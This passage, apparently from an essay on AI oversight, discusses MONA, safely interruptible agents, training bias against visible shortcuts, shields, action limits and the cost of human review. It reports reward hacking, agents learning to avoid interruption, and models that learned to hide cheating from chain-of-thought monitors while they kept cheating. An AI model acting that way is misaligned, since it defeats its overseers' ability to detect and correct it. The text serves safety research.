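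Shah responds to similar doubts in the discussion of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, using the example of an agent that books restaurant tables. The overseer might mistakenly approve a click on the wrong link, but would see the history and approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. Shah also suggests letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each action, and grouping perhaps a hundred clicks into one step. The agent could explain its reasons, which would give the overseer some of the missing context but also give the agent more opportunity to persuade. Chatbots already learn from human ratings of single responses, and *MONA Three Month Later* (2025) describes this training as similar to MONA.

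These replies are convincing for everyday tasks, but Byrnes is concerned with systems that make discoveries. The disagreement depends on whether the best long-horizon strategies would make sense to a well-informed person with time to study them. Careful approval could preserve much of their value if most would make sense, but not if they resemble AlphaGo's Move 37. Go, however, has an exact definition of winning, so an incomprehensible move that wins is still a good one. In a business that maximises measured profit, an incomprehensible plan that scores well could be brilliant, or it could exploit flaws in the profit measure.

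Byrnes also objects that MONA doesn't determine what goals the agent learns. An agent trained to predict an auditor's judgement has to think about the future, because the auditor does, and it could come to care about that future. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that reward doesn't determine an agent's goals and that their method offers no guarantee.

In 2026, Heath tested MONA with an imperfect overseer by replacing the ideal approval in the camera environment with learned approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may not have learned enough to hack. The overseer had also learned from examples labelled as hacking, although MONA's main attraction is that overseers don't need to recognise hacking. How much MONA reduces performance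 on long, realistic tasks has not been measured.

### How supervision changes what the agent learns

When an overseer interrupts an agent, this also changes the data the agent learns from, and the agent can learn to avoid the overseer. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person carries the robot back indoors. The designers want the robot to keep choosing the more valuable job and not to learn that going out leads to interruptions.

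Whether the robot learns to stay inside depends on the algorithm. Suppose sorting earns a reward of 1 and carrying earns 1.6, but a person interrupts half the trips, which then earn nothing. Q-learning estimates the value of going out from the best action available there, which is still to carry a box, so its estimate stays at 1.6. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action that actually came next. Its estimate is the average of 1.6 and 0, or 0.8, which is less than the 1 from sorting, so the robot stays inside.

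Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that Sarsa can be made so if its updates use the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one. The guarantee applies in the long run and requires the agent to keep exploring. It also assumes that the interruption only replaces the agent's actions. If the overseer also subtracts reward, Q-learning will learn to avoid being interrupted.

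Policy-gradient methods, which are used to train most language-model agents, have the same weakness as Sarsa. They use the return of the whole run, so an interruption counts against every action that came before it. Discarding interrupted runs removes this penalty but still biases the data toward shortcuts the overseer misses. Suppose an agent uses an open and a hidden version of a shortcut equally often, and both earn the same above-average reward. If the overseer interrupts half the runs that use the open version and none that use the hidden one, the remaining data contain twice as many hidden shortcuts as open ones, and training strengthens the hidden version twice as much.

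Penalising a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and it learned to hide its intent but kept cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who measured only the open ones would have concluded that the penalty worked. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Baker and colleagues also advise against putting strong training pressure on it.

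Leaving a model's reasoning unpenalised may not be enough to keep it informative. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025) reports experiments in toy environments that penalised only the final output. When the output was penalised for admitting a certain form of cheating, the model also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning.

A model can hide its reasoning without being penalized for revealing it. In one run of the loan experiment, the MONA team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the results were almost the same. The team suspects that earlier safety training had already made the model less likely to mention nationality, which made a hidden signal easier to learn. Keeping a monitor out of the reward removes one incentive to hide reasoning, but doesn't ensure that the reasoning a model shows is complete.

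### Limits outside the policy

An owner can also enforce limits outside the policy, so that the limits hold whatever the policy has learned. One way to do this is with a shield, a separate program that checks each action before it reaches the environment and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed the method for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018).

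A shield has to account for future steps, because a violation can become unavoidable before it happens. The designer starts with the set of all states that break no rule, removes each state from which every action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. In each remaining state, at least one action is certain to keep the agent inside the set, and the shield allows only such actions. An agent that starts inside the set therefore never breaks a rule, even during training.

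This guarantee depends on the model of the environment. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so its shield must brake at least 40 metres before an obstacle. On ice, where the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres, and a shield that brakes at 40 metres lets it crash. A designer can assume ice everywhere, but the car will then brake far too early on dry roads. The model must include everything that could happen, but it doesn't have to predict which of those things will. Engineers can write such a model for a car on a test track, but nobody has one for customers or the internet.

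Limiting an agent's actions requires less knowledge, because a company can cap its spending or prevent it from deleting files without modelling what would happen otherwise. But an agent limited to \$100 per payment can still spend \$5,000 in 50 payments, so the owner also needs to cap the total. The limits also cover only the actions the designer thought of. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the real world there are usually many ways to achieve the same result, which makes a safe set of actions hard to define.

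If an agent needs human approval for irreversible steps, its designers don't have to decide everything in advance. The agent can freely draft an email or edit a copy of a file, but must ask before sending the email or replacing the original. This guarantees that a person sees every step on the list of those needing approval, but someone still has to decide which steps belong on it. Deleting a file or its backup is harmless while the other exists, so a checker that labels each kind of deletion "reversible" will let the agent delete both without asking.

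A policy can also come to depend on the limits placed on it. If a shield corrects every dangerous action during training, the policy may never learn to avoid those actions itself, and would then be safe only while the shield is running.

### The cost of review

Human review takes more time as tasks get longer. In the set-up that Zhang cites, a software repair took about 64 turns. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each turn, one repair takes 32 minutes to review. A company that runs 1,000 repairs a day would need about 67 reviewers working eight-hour days. If only two steps per repair need approval and each approval takes two minutes, the company would need about eight reviewers.

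Reviewing every step can also cause unnecessary interruptions. If a reviewer wrongly stops 1% of acceptable steps, a 64-step task has a 53% chance of finishing without a false alarm. Reviewers who notice that nearly every alarm is false may start approving steps without reading them.

During training, an overseer can review a random sample of steps. Checking one step in 20 takes a twentieth of the work and still rewards the same behaviour on average, though the signal is noisier. Sampling protects much less well once the system is in use. If a harmful plan has three steps, a 5% sample includes at least one of them only 14% of the time, and the reviewer may approve that step anyway.

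Larger steps reduce the number of reviews but make each one harder, because more can go wrong within a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. Reviews at well-chosen checkpoints can help trace a failure to its cause, but a review that comes after an irreversible action can't prevent that action.

An AI reviewer costs far less than a person and can read every step. But using its verdicts as a training reward gives the agent an incentive to learn what the reviewer misses, and Park and Choi's judge missed a great deal even when no agent was being trained on its verdicts. Human reviewers can check a sample of the AI reviewer's verdicts against what happened. This costs less than having them review every step, but they have to look beyond the agent's own record.
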